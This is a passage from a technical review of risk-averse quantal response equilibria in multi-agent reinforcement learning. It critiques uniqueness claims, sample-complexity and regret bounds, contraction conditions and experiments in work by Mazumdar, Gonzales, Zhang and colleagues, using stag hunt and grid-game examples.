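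The stag hunt contradicts the claim of Gonzales and colleagues that an RQE with ordinary KL and entropy is always unique and obeys a Lipschitz bound. Switching from reverse KL to KL doesn't remove the stag equilibrium. The adversary's equation becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(x/(1 − x)) − 4τx

and at ε = 0.5 the stag equilibrium survives until τ ≈ 0.28, longer than under reverse KL.

No selection rule makes the chosen equilibrium change smoothly with the payoffs. With ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the only RQE has both hunters choosing stag most of the time when the payoff for hare is below 1.43, and almost always choosing hare when it is above 2.36. In most of the range between these values there are three RQE, and no continuous path leads from the stag equilibrium to the hare equilibrium as the payoff rises. A solver that keeps the stag equilibrium until it disappears returns x = 0.90 at a payoff of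 2.35 and x = 0.01 at 2.36. Any other rule must also jump somewhere, so the Lipschitz bound fails for every rule.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gonzales and colleagues are more careful and call the RQE "commonly unique under sufficient regularity". But alongside their bound they recommend a larger ε or a smaller τ for more stability, which is backwards. In that paper ε is a precision, so a larger ε means weaker regularisation, and a smaller τ means less caution. Following the advice would move both parameters toward Nash equilibrium. Anyone who wants to keep KL with entropy should check their game for multiple equilibria, for instance by starting the solver from many strategies.

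### What happens to nearly exact optimisers

Identical players who make very few mistakes need a large τ to satisfy the condition. Qu and colleagues note that players approach security strategies if ε goes to zero while τ goes to infinity, so agents designed this way end up near security strategies rather than near a Nash equilibrium.

We can bound how close the players get under reverse KL and entropy. For any share δ, the adversary can move all but δ of the imagined opponent's probability to the action that hurts most, at a cost of at most log(1/δ)/τ. If payoffs span a range R, the payoff that an RQE strategy guarantees against any opponent is therefore lower than the best possible guarantee by at most

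δR + log(1/δ)/τ + ε log N

With ε = 0.01, τ = 100, R = 4, two actions and δ = 1/400, this comes to 0.08. So in any two-action game with payoffs on the scale of the stag hunt's, these players nearly maximise their guaranteed payoff, whatever the other player is likely to do.

The weaker condition from 2026 doesn't change the conclusion. It lets τ fall from 100 to just above 25, where the same calculation with δ = 1/100 gives 0.23, but the bound still goes to zero with ε.

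The parameters can be chosen more freely if they differ between players, because only the product of all four matters. One player can be close to exact and risk-neutral if the other is far from one or both. For example, with ε₁ = τ₁ = 0.1, the weaker condition holds if ε₂τ₂ is above 6.25. The second player then acts very randomly, very cautiously or both, so it is easy to predict, and the first responds almost optimally.

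### The fit to human play

Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether their condition allows players to behave as people do, which matters for agents that have to deal with people. They used 13 laboratory games, one from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2003 study of risk aversion and twelve from a 2008 study by Selten and Chmura. Each is a two-player, two-action version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs. For every game, they found values of ε and τ that satisfy the condition and give an RQE within 1% of how often people chose each action on average.

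The fit is less impressive than it sounds. An experiment on such a game yields two numbers, the frequency of one action for each player, while the model has four parameters that can be chosen anew for each game. The game from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey shows how much freedom this gives:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up 53% of the time and Column plays Left 47% of the time. Row always earns more when Column plays Left, so a cautious Row assumes Column will play Left less often than it really does, which makes the safe action, Up, more attractive. With enough caution, Row prefers Up however Column really plays, and we can then choose ε to get any frequency of Up above one half. Similarly, a cautious Column prefers Left. If Column plays Left more than half the time, a less cautious Row can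 also play Up with any frequency below one half.

So whenever Column plays Left more than half the time, some RQE that satisfies the condition matches the result exactly. The same is true of some other results, and together these make up just over half of all possible pairs of frequencies. The model excludes some behaviour, such as Up 80% and Left 20%. Thirteen successful fits are better evidence than one, but they aren't thirteen independent tests, because the games are similar in design.

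The precision is also doubtful. Mazumdar and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, and found that the resulting strategies differed by 2% across about 20 runs, twice the claimed 1% error of the fit. Their parameters satisfy the stronger condition, so each game has only one RQE, and the differences must come from runs that hadn't fully converged.

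A better test would be to convert all the games to the same payoff unit, fit one ε and one τ to some of them, and predict play in the rest. The existing fits support only the weaker claim that agents can satisfy the condition and still play these games roughly as people do.

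## Computing and learning the equilibrium over a finite horizon

A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can compute an RQE of a finite-horizon game by backward induction, given a solver for individual stage games. A designer with only a simulator must first estimate the transitions. If the agents can only play the game from its start, they must also explore it, and if it has too many states to list, they must generalise from the states they have seen.

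### The backward algorithm

Mazumdar and colleagues let players be cautious about the environment as well as about each other. Besides the adversary that picks an imagined opponent, each player faces a second adversary that can replace the transition probabilities P with P̃, at a penalty of D_env(P̃, P).

The algorithm is a form of backward induction that does three things at each step.

1. For every player, state and joint action, it computes a Q-value under the least favourable transitions:

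   Qᵢ(s, **a**) = rᵢ(s, **a**) + min { Σ P̃(s′) Vᵢ(s′) + D_env(P̃, P) }

2. At every state, it gives the players' Q-values to a stage solver, which returns an RQE π of that stage game.

3. It computes each player's value at the state, for use at the step before:

   Vᵢ(s) = min { πᵢᵀQᵢp + Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ } − εᵢνᵢ(πᵢ)

The first minimum is over transition probabilities P̃ and the second is over imagined opponents p. Mazumdar and colleagues define V as a loss, with the opposite sign, but add it to the reward as if it were a payoff. Anyone who implements their pseudocode has to flip the sign of V in that sum.

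For example, suppose one of the two hunters, the guide, decides for both whether to rest at the camp, which earns each of them 1.5, or walk to the forest. If they walk, they reach the forest with probability 0.9, and otherwise get lost and earn nothing. Both hunters use reverse KL and entropy with ε = 0.5 and τ = 2, and a KL penalty for the environment, also with τ = 2.

The algorithm starts in the forest, where each hunter chooses stag 2% of the time. The forest is worth 2.01 to each, of which 0.05 comes from the entropy term. The algorithm then moves back to the camp, where walking is worth 0.9 × 2.01 = 1.81 on average. The adversary raises the chance of getting lost from 10% to 86%, which lowers the Q-value of walking to 1.08, including the adversary's penalty. The guide therefore walks 30% of the time, compared with 65% without caution about the path. The camp is worth 1.68 to the guide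 and 1.33 to the other hunter, who earns no entropy bonus there and is cautious about what the guide will do.

### What the theorem guarantees

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the result is an RQE of the Markov game if the penalties Dᵢ and the parameters meet the same conditions as in a one-shot game. Under these conditions, no-regret learning can solve every stage. The theorem places no further condition on the environment's penalty, because that penalty changes only the payoffs of the stage games, and the conditions don't depend on payoffs.

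RQE has an advantage over QRE in long games. A pair of ε and τ that satisfies the RQE condition at the last step satisfies it at every step, whereas the temperature that guarantees a unique QRE rises with the horizon.

The players' behaviour can still change a lot over the game, because larger payoffs have the same effect as a lower ε and a higher τ. In a 100-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, payoffs can differ by at most 1 at the last step but by up to 100 at the first. Players with ε = τ = 1 may therefore act at the first step as if they had ε = 0.01 and τ = 100 in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and so nearly play security strategies. A designer can prevent this by making ε proportional to the number of steps left and τ inversely proportional to it. This keeps ετ the same, so the condition still holds.

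The theorem's definition of equilibrium requires only that no player gains by changing its policy at a single step. In an ordinary Markov game, this also rules out gains from changing several steps at once. Here it does so only if the values passed back from later steps include the regulariser. The algorithm includes it but the definition does not, so a policy that meets the definition may still let a player gain by changing several steps.

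Under the definition, the forest in the example is worth 1.96 to a hunter at the camp. The hunter could raise this to 2 by also planning never to hunt stag there. Checking one step at a time would miss this gain. If the values include the regulariser, the small chance of hunting stag is already optimal in the forest, and the gain disappears. It is safest to include the regulariser both in the algorithm and in any check of its output.

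With that convention, the total effect of solver errors grows at most linearly with the horizon H. If no player can improve its objective by more than δ in any stage game, no player can gain more than Hδ by changing its policy at all H steps. Over 200 steps, a stage tolerance of 0.001 allows a total gain of up to 0.2.

### The cliff walk

Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two agents on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its own goal, −2 for falling off a cliff, and 0 for an ordinary step. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 when the agents are close together, so each agent makes the other's path more dangerous.

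The paper shows the agents' paths for two parameter settings. In one, the first agent takes a long route away from the cliff, and the second stays out of the first agent's way and never reaches its own goal. In the other, both reach their goals by a riskier path, and the first agent waits in a corner until the second has passed.

The example shows that the parameters affect behaviour in a sensible direction. It doesn't show that RQE is better than the alternatives, because RQE isn't compared with a Nash or risk-neutral solution and the results don't include how often the agents fall.

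This small grid has 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of positions and 200 steps, which makes about 259,000 stage games. The paper uses 10,000 gradient steps to solve each of its one-shot games. At that rate, solving the grid would take about 2.6 billion gradient steps.

### Learning from a simulator

If the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available, Mazumdar and colleagues draw N next states for every state, step and joint action. They use the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities and run the same algorithm.

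Their theorem on the number of samples is unusable as printed, because N appears on both sides of the inequality and one symbol stands for both the tolerance and the probability of failure. The proof gives a usable version. With probability at least 1 − q, no player can gain more than δ by changing one step of its policy if

N ≥ 64 L² H² S log(2SHA/q) / δ²

where S is the number of states and A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ is the number of joint actions. L measures how sensitive the environment's penalty is to errors in the estimated probabilities. Since the simulator has to supply N samples for each of S × H × A combinations, the total grows as

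S² · H³ · A · L² / δ²

up to constants and logarithms.

For a game with 100 states, ten steps, two players with five actions each, and L = 1, suppose we accept a gain of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward, and a 5% chance of failure. Each combination then needs about 9 million samples, and all 25,000 need about 220 billion. With ten players, the total rises to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

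The bound is probably loose. It contains S², while the 2024 bound of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues for robust Markov games contains only S. The extra factor of S arises because the proof requires the whole distribution over next states to be accurate, although the players only need accurate values.

The theorem also excludes the KL penalty used in the cliff walk. If a next state is possible but never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero, and the KL penalty for giving it any positive probability is infinite, which no finite L can bound. Mazumdar and colleagues say that similar guarantees hold for a family of divergences that includes KL, but they don't prove it.

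### Linear features and optimism

A table of values is impossible when there are too many states to list. Linear function approximation replaces it with a list of d numbers, called features, that describe each combination of state and joint action. Write φ(s, **a**) for this list. If rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features, the Q-function of a risk-neutral player is too:

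Qᵢ(s, **a**) = wᵢ · φ(s, **a**)

The players then have to learn only d weights per player and step, however many states there are.

The features must describe combinations of actions. If they described each player's action separately, a player's payoff would be a sum of one term per player's action, and its best action would never depend on what the others do. The rewards of the stag hunt need three features, for whether both hunters hunt stag, whether the first hunts hare, and whether the second hunts hare. An arbitrary game with ten players and five actions each may need nearly ten million features for a single state.

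Players without a simulator also have to explore. If their first attempt at a good action goes badly, they may never try it again. Optimistic algorithms therefore add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the players have rarely tried. The players then either earn a high reward or learn that their estimate was too high.

In 2023 Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo combined linear features, optimism and Nash equilibrium in an algorithm called NQ-OVI (Nash Q-learning with optimistic value iteration). The number of episodes in its guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The algorithm still needs a Nash solver, though, which can be slow and can return a different equilibrium when the estimates change slightly.

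### How RQRE-OVI works

Gonzales and colleagues replace the Nash solver with one for RQE and call the resulting algorithm RQRE-OVI. Before each episode, it goes through the game's steps from last to first.

It first fits each player's weights w by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights. The inputs are the features of what the players did at this step in each earlier episode, and the targets are the rewards they received plus the current estimate of the next state's value.

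Next comes the bonus. The estimate for a state and joint action with features φ becomes

Q = min { w · φ + β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), B }

where Λ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier episodes, β sets the size of the bonus, and B is a ceiling on values. If each combination has its own feature and λ = 1, the bonus after m visits is β/√(m + 1), so it falls to a tenth of its initial size after 99 visits.

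The algorithm then solves the stage games defined by these optimistic Q-values to get the next-state values for the regression one step earlier. It needs to solve them only at states the players have visited. Finally, the players play the episode, solving the stage game at each state they reach, and add what happened to the record.

This can still require many calls to the solver, because the estimates change after every episode. If the players rarely see the same state twice, 10,000 episodes of ten steps require about 450 million stage solutions.

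### The regret bound

Gonzales and colleagues measure progress by regret. After each episode, they take the most that any player could have gained from the starting state by deviating at any or all steps, in terms of its own risk-averse and regularised objective. The regret is the sum of these gains over K episodes. They state that with high probability it is at most of order

L · B · √(K d³ H³) + K · H · (e_env + L(e_pol + e_eq))

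up to logarithms. L here measures how strongly an error in the next state's value affects the current one, and it is 1 for entropic risk. The three errors come from estimating the environment's risk, estimating the risk from opponents, and solving the stage games.

The argument for the first term relies on optimism. With enough data, the optimistic Q-values are at least as high as the true ones for every deviation. Since the players' policies are in equilibrium in the optimistic stage games, no deviation has a true value above the optimistic value of those policies. A player's gain from deviating is therefore at most the gap between the policies' optimistic and true values, which shrinks as the bonuses do.

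With entropy as the regulariser, the ceiling on values is

B = H (1 + log |Aᵢ| / ε)

where |Aᵢ| is the largest number of actions any player has and ε is the precision, or inverse temperature. Suppose there are ten features, ten steps and five actions per player, the precision is 10 (a temperature of 0.1), and L is 1. Then B = 10 × (1 + 1.61/10) = 11.6, and √(d³H³) = 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 11,600 √K, and the average gain per episode is at most 11,600/√K.

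| Episodes K | Bound on the average gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 |
| 1 million | 11.6 |
| 135 million | 1 |

No player can gain more than B = 11.6, so the bound is informative only after a million episodes. The bound on the average gain falls to 1, a tenth of the highest possible reward, after about 135 million episodes. Because it applies to the average over all episodes, it doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. A designer could draw one episode at random and use its policy.

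Gonzales and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more exact players have lower regret. The effect on the first term is small here. Perfectly exact players would have B = 10, which would reduce the number of episodes needed by about a quarter. But if those players had ordinary caution, or none, the stage games would be as hard to solve as those in NQ-OVI.

The first term doesn't depend on how cautious the players are about each other, which seems too optimistic. Suppose an action earns 1 unless the partner makes a mistake, which happens once in 1,000 rounds and reduces the reward to 0. Under entropic risk with τ = 20, the action is worth only 0.35. A player who has never seen the mistake can't know this, and seeing it once takes about 1,000 rounds. At higher τ, even rarer mistakes matter. The regression is accurate where the players have plenty of data, but a cautious player's value can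 depend on events they have hardly seen, so the number of episodes needed should grow with τ.

### What the bound assumes

The second term of the bound grows in proportion to K, so more data doesn't reduce its contribution to the average gain. With ten steps and L = 1, a stage error e_eq of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the average.

For KL with entropy, Gonzales and colleagues bound this error by a constant times B√(Δ/τ), where Δ is the stage solver's duality gap and τ is the lowest risk aversion among the players. If the constant is 1 and τ = 1, an error of 0.01 requires a gap of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. They give a general rate for no-regret learning of roughly √(log |Aᵢ| / T) per player after T steps, at which two players would need about 12 trillion steps for each stage game. So in practice, the method needs a solver whose error shrinks exponentially, which extragradient achieves in strongly monotone games.

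However, KL with entropy doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity at any fixed ε and τ. KL with the log-barrier does when the parameters meet the condition from the previous sections, but the log-barrier has no upper limit, so B would be infinite. Keeping every probability above a floor fixes this. With five actions, a floor of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, B rises from 11.6 to about 20. The bound then requires about three times as many episodes, but if τ is above 2.5 for identical players, every stage game has a single equilibrium that a fast solver can find.

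A unique equilibrium also matters for the proof. The regression targets depend on the same data as the regression, so the proof has to show that the estimates are accurate for every value function the algorithm might produce. Proofs usually do this by approximating these functions with a finite set, which works if similar Q-values lead to similar stage values. If the solver switches between equilibria, similar Q-values can lead to very different stage values.

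Another assumption is that the rewards, transitions and equilibrium Q-values are linear in the features. Gonzales and colleagues write that linear rewards and transitions make the Q-function of every policy linear. This is true for players who are risk-neutral about the environment, but not for players who are cautious about it. Suppose a path leads to a forest worth 2 with probability q and otherwise gets the hunters lost, and the features are q and 1 − q. A linear function that gives 2 at q = 1 and 0 at q = 0 must give 1 at q = 0.5. Under entropic risk with τ = 2, the path is worth only 0.34 at q = 0.5. The simplest remedy is to make players cautious only about each other, which keeps the Q-function linear.

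Finally, the algorithm is centralised, because the stage solver needs every player's Q-values and the bonus depends on all players' actions. Companies that own different agents would therefore have to share their agents' rewards and data during training. If every stage game has a unique equilibrium, each company could run the computation separately on the shared data and get the same policies. Gonzales and colleagues leave decentralising the bonus to future work.

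### Comparison with coarse correlated equilibrium

The guarantees for CCEs are stronger in most respects, except that players need a common signal to follow one.

| | RQE | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | Polynomial time if ε and τ meet a condition | Polynomial time for every game |
| Samples from a simulator | Grow with the product of the action counts | Can grow with their sum |
| Many states | Features of joint actions, and an accurate stage solver | Separate features for each player can be enough |
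| During play | Players act independently | Players need a common signal |

The difference in the number of samples needed matters most with many players. In V-learning, each player learns only about its own actions, while in the RQE algorithm, a player's adversary chooses among all combinations of the opponents' actions, so the algorithm needs an estimate for each combination. With ten players and five actions each, there are about two million combinations per adversary.

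Cui, Zhang and Du showed in 2023 how to learn CCEs in games with large state spaces when each player has its own linear features. The number of samples required does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

This reduction in samples is also possible in robust games. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player's uncertainty set depends on both the environment and the combined behaviour of the other players. With a simulator, its algorithm learns a robust CCE from a number of samples polynomial in all the relevant parameters. Nobody has yet proved a similar bound for RQE, so agents that must act independently currently need far more data as their number grows.

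## Computing stationary policies over an infinite horizon

Backward induction starts from a last step, which an infinite-horizon discounted game doesn't have. Cutting the game off after a few hundred steps provides one, but the resulting policy depends on the step number. To get a stationary policy, repeating the backward step would have to eventually stop changing the values and the strategies. This doesn't always happen. In the earlier example of a NOT gate that feeds into itself, the solution alternates between 0 and 1 however far back the induction runs.

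Repeating the backward step is certain to converge if the step is a contraction. Let T be the backward step, which turns a table of Q-values for every player, state and joint action into the table for one step earlier. The distance between two tables is the largest absolute difference between matching entries. T is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most some factor γ₀ below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T then has exactly one fixed point, and repeating T converges to it from any starting table. With γ₀ = 0.9, 44 repetitions reduce the distance to the fixed point by at least 99%.

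For a single agent, T is a contraction with factor γ, because the value of the best action never changes by more than the Q-values do. With a Nash solver, T can fail to be a contraction. In the earlier stag hunt under risk dominance, raising the hare payoff by 0.02 lowered the forest's value from 4 to 2.01. At γ = 0.9, T turns that 0.02 difference into a difference of 1.79.

### The risk-averse Bellman operator

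In 2025, Zhang and Mazumdar put an RQE solver in place of the Nash solver. Leaving out caution about the transitions, which their version allows, their operator is

(TQ)ᵢ(s, **a**) = rᵢ(s, **a**) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, **a**) vᵢ(Q(s′))

Here Q(s′) is the stage game at the next state s′, and vᵢ is player i's value in the RQE of that game, including the penalty and the regulariser. The definition assumes that every stage game has only one RQE.

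If T leaves a table unchanged, the policies that play the RQE of each stage game form a stationary RQE of the Markov game. In 2026, Zhang and Mazumdar proved the converse too, so finding a stationary RQE amounts to finding a fixed point of T.

Suppose two hunters visit the same forest every day, using reverse KL and entropy with ε = 0.5 and τ = 2. Each visit is worth 2.01 to each hunter, so at γ = 0.9 the whole game is worth 2.01/(1 − 0.9) = 20.1 to each. Future visits add the same amount to every payoff, so they don't affect what the hunters choose to hunt, and applying T repeatedly converges for any γ below 1. Convergence is harder to guarantee when today's actions change tomorrow's state.

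### How the contraction works

Suppose no payoff in a stage game changes by more than η. If the opponent's strategy stayed the same, a player's payoff against every imagined opponent would change by at most η, so its value would too.

But the opponent's strategy changes too. It affects the player's objective only through the penalty, since the player calculates its payoff against the imagined opponent. Let L be the most that D/τ can change per unit change in the opponent's real strategy. In an α-strongly monotone game, the earlier Lipschitz bound limits the change in strategy to 2(√A₁ + √A₂)η/α. The player's value therefore changes by at most

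(1 + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)/α) η

T multiplies this by γ, so it is a contraction if

**γ < α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂))**

With two actions each and L = 1, the condition requires these values of α:

| Discount factor γ | α must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 560 |

At α = 1, a reward one step away therefore keeps at most 15% of its weight, and a reward two steps away keeps at most about 2%.

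An α of 560 would make players almost indifferent to their payoffs. Strong monotonicity requires the weighted regulariser to be strongly convex with constant α. With two actions, a player then chooses the better one with probability at most 1/2 + d/(2α), where d is the difference in payoff. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward at γ = 0.99 is at most 100. With α = 560, if one action were worth 100 more than the other, a player would choose it at most 59% of the time. If it were worth 1 more, the player would choose it at most 50.1% of the time.

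### An assumption that no penalty meets

The published proof instead handles the change in the opponent's strategy by assuming that the penalty D is a metric, meaning a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality. But strong monotonicity also requires D to be strongly convex in the imagined strategy, and a metric cannot be strongly convex.

To see why, take two strategies and their midpoint. Strong convexity makes the distance from the midpoint to each endpoint less than half the distance between the endpoints. Going through the midpoint would then be shorter than going directly, violating the triangle inequality. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality but isn't strongly convex. Squared distance is strongly convex, but it violates the triangle inequality because two steps of length 1/2 have squared lengths that add up to 1/2, while a single step of length 1 has a squared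 length of 1.

As stated, the theorem therefore covers no penalty. The derivation in the previous subsection fixes this because it requires only that D be Lipschitz in the opponent's real strategy. Squared distance is, and the discount condition stays the same.

The 2026 paper keeps the assumption about metrics but adds a separate case for KL with the log-barrier. This case doesn't need the triangle inequality, because the log-barrier keeps every equilibrium probability above a floor, where KL is Lipschitz in the opponent's strategy. However, the discount condition is strict. With ε = τ = 1, two actions each and rewards between 0 and 1, the floor is about 1/3, L is about 3 and α is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.03. The printed condition also divides by τ twice, although the proof justifies doing so only once, which makes the condition too lenient when τ is above 1.

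### A limit on the discount factor

The table above is too optimistic, because a designer can't raise α indefinitely while keeping L at 1. A penalty is normally zero when the imagined strategy equals the real one. Strong convexity then makes D/τ at least α/2 times the squared distance between the two strategies, while the Lipschitz condition makes it at most L times the distance. Two pure strategies are √2 apart, so both bounds can hold only if α is at most √2·L.

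With this value of α, the discount condition becomes γ < 0.2 when each player has two actions, and about γ < 0.1 when each has ten. No choice of ε and τ raises this limit. At γ = 0.2, all rewards after the current step combined are worth at most a quarter of the largest single reward. The theorem therefore applies only to games in which future rewards matter little, although Zhang and Mazumdar describe their algorithm as convergent for all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games.

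The limit comes from the proof, though, and T may still be a contraction above it. The proof uses a single constant α for the players and their adversaries, but a large τ weakens only the adversaries' penalties. If we measure the two separately, the opponent's strategy moves by an amount proportional to √(τ/ε), and the penalty scales the effect of that movement by 1/τ. The total effect is therefore proportional to 1/√(ετ), which shrinks as τ grows.

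For example, suppose the penalty is half the squared distance and the regulariser is half the squared length of the strategy. If each player has two actions and γ = 0.99, this argument guarantees a contraction when ετ is above about 80,000. Players with ετ this large either choose almost at random or prepare for nearly the worst opponent, so they hardly respond to each other.

### From Q-learning to actor-critic

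Zhang and Mazumdar propose the update

Q ← (1 − κ)Q + κ TQ

with a step size κ that shrinks over time. They call it Q-learning, but each update requires the transition probabilities and the exact RQE of every stage game. It is a slowed-down version of repeating T.

Their 2026 algorithm needs neither. It is an actor-critic method, which means that it updates policies (the actor) and value estimates (the critic) side by side. Each round has three parts:

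1. At every state, each player and its imagined adversary take one gradient step of size η in the stage game given by the current Q-values.
2. The players act in the environment for a number of moves and record the rewards and next states.
3. The critic moves each Q-value a small share κ of the way toward the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the current strategies.

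In single-agent actor-critic methods, the critic usually learns faster, so the actor updates the policy using accurate values, and the policy improves steadily. In a game, a step that helps one player can hurt another, so steady improvement isn't guaranteed. Zhang and Mazumdar instead rely on the contraction, which requires the strategies to stay close to the equilibrium of the current stage games, so the actor must learn faster than the critic.

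The proof tracks the distance of the strategies from the current stage equilibria and the distance of the Q-values from the fixed point. An actor step reduces the first distance. A critic step reduces the second, but it also changes the stage games and so moves their equilibria. If κ is small enough relative to η, a weighted sum of the two distances shrinks every round.

The abstract of the conference version, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic in Risk-averse MARL* (2026), calls the algorithm two-timescale, but the longer paper calls it single-timescale. In the longer paper's theorems, the two step sizes keep a fixed ratio, which is what "single-timescale" usually means.

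### Convergence rate and conditions

If the transition probabilities are known and the step sizes are constant, the error after each round is at most 1 − (1 − γ₀)κ/2 times the error before it. At γ₀ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01, the error halves in about 1,400 rounds or fewer. If both step sizes shrink like 1/t, the error falls only as a power of 1/t.

Learning from samples is slower, because the critic updates a Q-value only when the players visit that state and take that joint action. The rate therefore also depends on d, a lower bound on how often each combination occurs. In a game with 100 equally common states and four equally likely joint actions, d is 0.0025. With the same γ₀ and κ, the bound on the squared error takes about 550,000 rounds to halve. The theorem also requires at least 22,000 moves per round here, even if each state is independent of the one before, so each halving takes about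 12 billion moves. With a constant step size, the theorem guarantees convergence only to within an error proportional to κ.

These theorems assume that T is a contraction, so the limits on γ still apply. They also require smooth penalties and regularisers, which for KL and the log-barrier means keeping probabilities above a floor. The players must keep returning to every state under every policy, and each action must have some minimum probability during training. Training is centralised because each adversary's update uses the other player's current policy, but the players can act independently afterwards.

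### Checking a run without a contraction

If T isn't known to be a contraction, a designer can still run the algorithm and check the result by solving every stage game with the final Q-values, applying T once, and computing r, the largest change in any entry. If r is zero, the policies are a stationary RQE.

A small r also limits how much any player could improve its own risk-adjusted objective. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that once the opponent's policy is fixed, the problem between a player and its adversary is zero-sum, and its Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ, whatever γ is. The possible improvement is therefore at most 2r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a change of r = 0.001 limits the gain to 0.2, when total rewards can reach 100. We can use this bound to check whether a particular run succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee success in advance.

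### The deep-learning version

For large state spaces, Zhang and Mazumdar replace the tables with neural networks. Each player has a policy network, an adversary network and two Q-networks, and uses the more pessimistic of the two Q-estimates. The networks train on batches of 256 past moves. The actor and critic networks have the same learning rate, but copies of the Q-networks serve as the slow critic. These copies supply the critic's targets and move 0.2% of the way toward the current Q-networks at each update.

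Making the policies cautious adds only the adversary networks, because each player shares its Q-networks with its adversary and only the real players act in the environment. No convergence theorem covers this version.

### Experiments

The inspection game described earlier is a one-shot game and doesn't test the critic. The theorems don't cover the two experiments with Markov games. Both use γ = 0.99 and pair KL with entropy, a combination that isn't strongly monotone at any fixed ε. Zhang and Mazumdar chose entropy because the unbounded log-barrier makes training unstable, and they acknowledge that some of their settings don't meet the monotonicity condition.

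In the first, two agents start in the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. They can go to a shared cooperation zone or each to its own defection zone, which an agent can't leave once it has entered. When both have reached a zone, they earn these rewards at every step:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Zhang and Mazumdar trained ten pairs of cautious agents (ε = 0.2, τ = 5) and ten risk-neutral pairs. Each run had 20,000 episodes of 50 steps. The cautious agents' reward curves were consistent across runs and levelled off much sooner, while the risk-neutral curves varied from run to run and some never settled. Five runs each of MAPPO and MADDPG, two widely used multi-agent learning algorithms, were also unstable.

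We can see why by treating the table as a one-shot game. At ε = 0.2 without caution, the game has three quantal response equilibria. In two of them, one player cooperates 92% of the time and the other 1%, and separate runs may head toward either one. With τ = 5, the game has a single RQE, in which both players cooperate 92% of the time and earn 1.95 each. The risk-neutral agents in the experiment also had an entropy term, so the comparison tests the effect of caution.

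However, whether caution leads to a good outcome depends on the game. Here cooperation is the safer choice, since it earns at least 0.5 and defection may earn nothing. In the stag hunt, the same caution leads both hunters to choose hare, although both would do better if they chose stag.

The second experiment uses Simple Tag, a game in which two slow pursuers chase a faster evader around obstacles. Zhang and Mazumdar first trained all three agents together, then fixed the evader's policy and trained new pursuers for 50,000 episodes with ε = 0.02 and τ = 1. These are the average final rewards and standard deviations over five runs:

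| Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 ± 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 ± 4.91 |
| MADDPG | 30.20 ± 9.53 |

The lead over MAPPO is half its standard error, and the lead over MADDPG is about one and a half times its standard error, so five runs don't establish a higher reward than either. The runs are convincing evidence of a smaller spread than MADDPG's, but not of a smaller spread than MAPPO's. Risk aversion made the learning curves more consistent than those of the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm, with a similar final reward.

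Simple Tag also provides little evidence about general-sum games. With the evader fixed, both pursuers receive the same reward for a catch, so a planner could treat them as a single agent.

### Why this doesn't contradict the hardness results

Stationary CCEs remain PPAD-hard to compute. Zhang and Mazumdar's algorithms compute a stationary RQE instead, in which players maximise a different objective. A stationary RQE needn't be close to a Nash equilibrium or a CCE, so a fast method for finding one doesn't provide a fast way to compute a stationary CCE.

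The contraction also rules out the large circuits used in the hardness proofs. These circuits pass values from state to state, and the contraction shrinks any change in those values at each transition. If T has contraction factor 0.9, a change in the values at one state shrinks to at most about 12% of its size after 20 transitions.

In exchange, the designer gives up any general guarantee of low exploitability.

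A designer who needs a guarantee at γ = 0.99 can instead truncate the game to a finite horizon and use the backward algorithm for RQE. Its conditions on ε and τ don't depend on the discount factor, but the policy it computes is time-dependent.

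## Testing the learned policies with noisy and unfamiliar partners

The methods in the previous sections prepare an agent for partners who follow the same equilibrium or depart from it in ways that incur only a small penalty. After training, the agent may meet partners who make other mistakes or have learned other habits. No theorem so far guarantees good results with such partners, so the designer has to test the agent with them.

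### Three tests

Exploitability is the most a player can gain by deviating from its policy. For RQE policies, we can measure it in two games. In the adjusted game, where each player's objective includes the penalty and the regulariser, high exploitability means that the solver hasn't converged. In the original game, exploitability measures how much payoff a player gives up through caution and randomness when its partners behave as expected.

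If the game has too many states for an exact calculation, the designer can train a new agent against the frozen partners and measure how much more it earns than the policy it replaces. The new agent may miss the best deviation, so this gain is only a lower bound on exploitability in the original game.

In another test, the partner errs with a fixed probability at each step, taking a different action from the one its policy chose. Gonzales and colleagues report retention, the return at a given noise level divided by the return without noise.

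Cross-play pairs agents that did not train together. They may come from separate runs of one algorithm or from different algorithms.

These tests can disagree even in the one-shot stag hunt. Suppose one pair of agents has learned to hunt stag and another to hunt hare:

| | Stag hunter | Hare hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0 | 0 |
| Return with its trained partner | 4 | 2 |
| Return if a stag-hunting partner switches to hare 30% of the time | 2.8 | 2 |
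| Retention at 30% noise | 70% | 100% |
| Return with an agent from the other pair | 0 | 2 |

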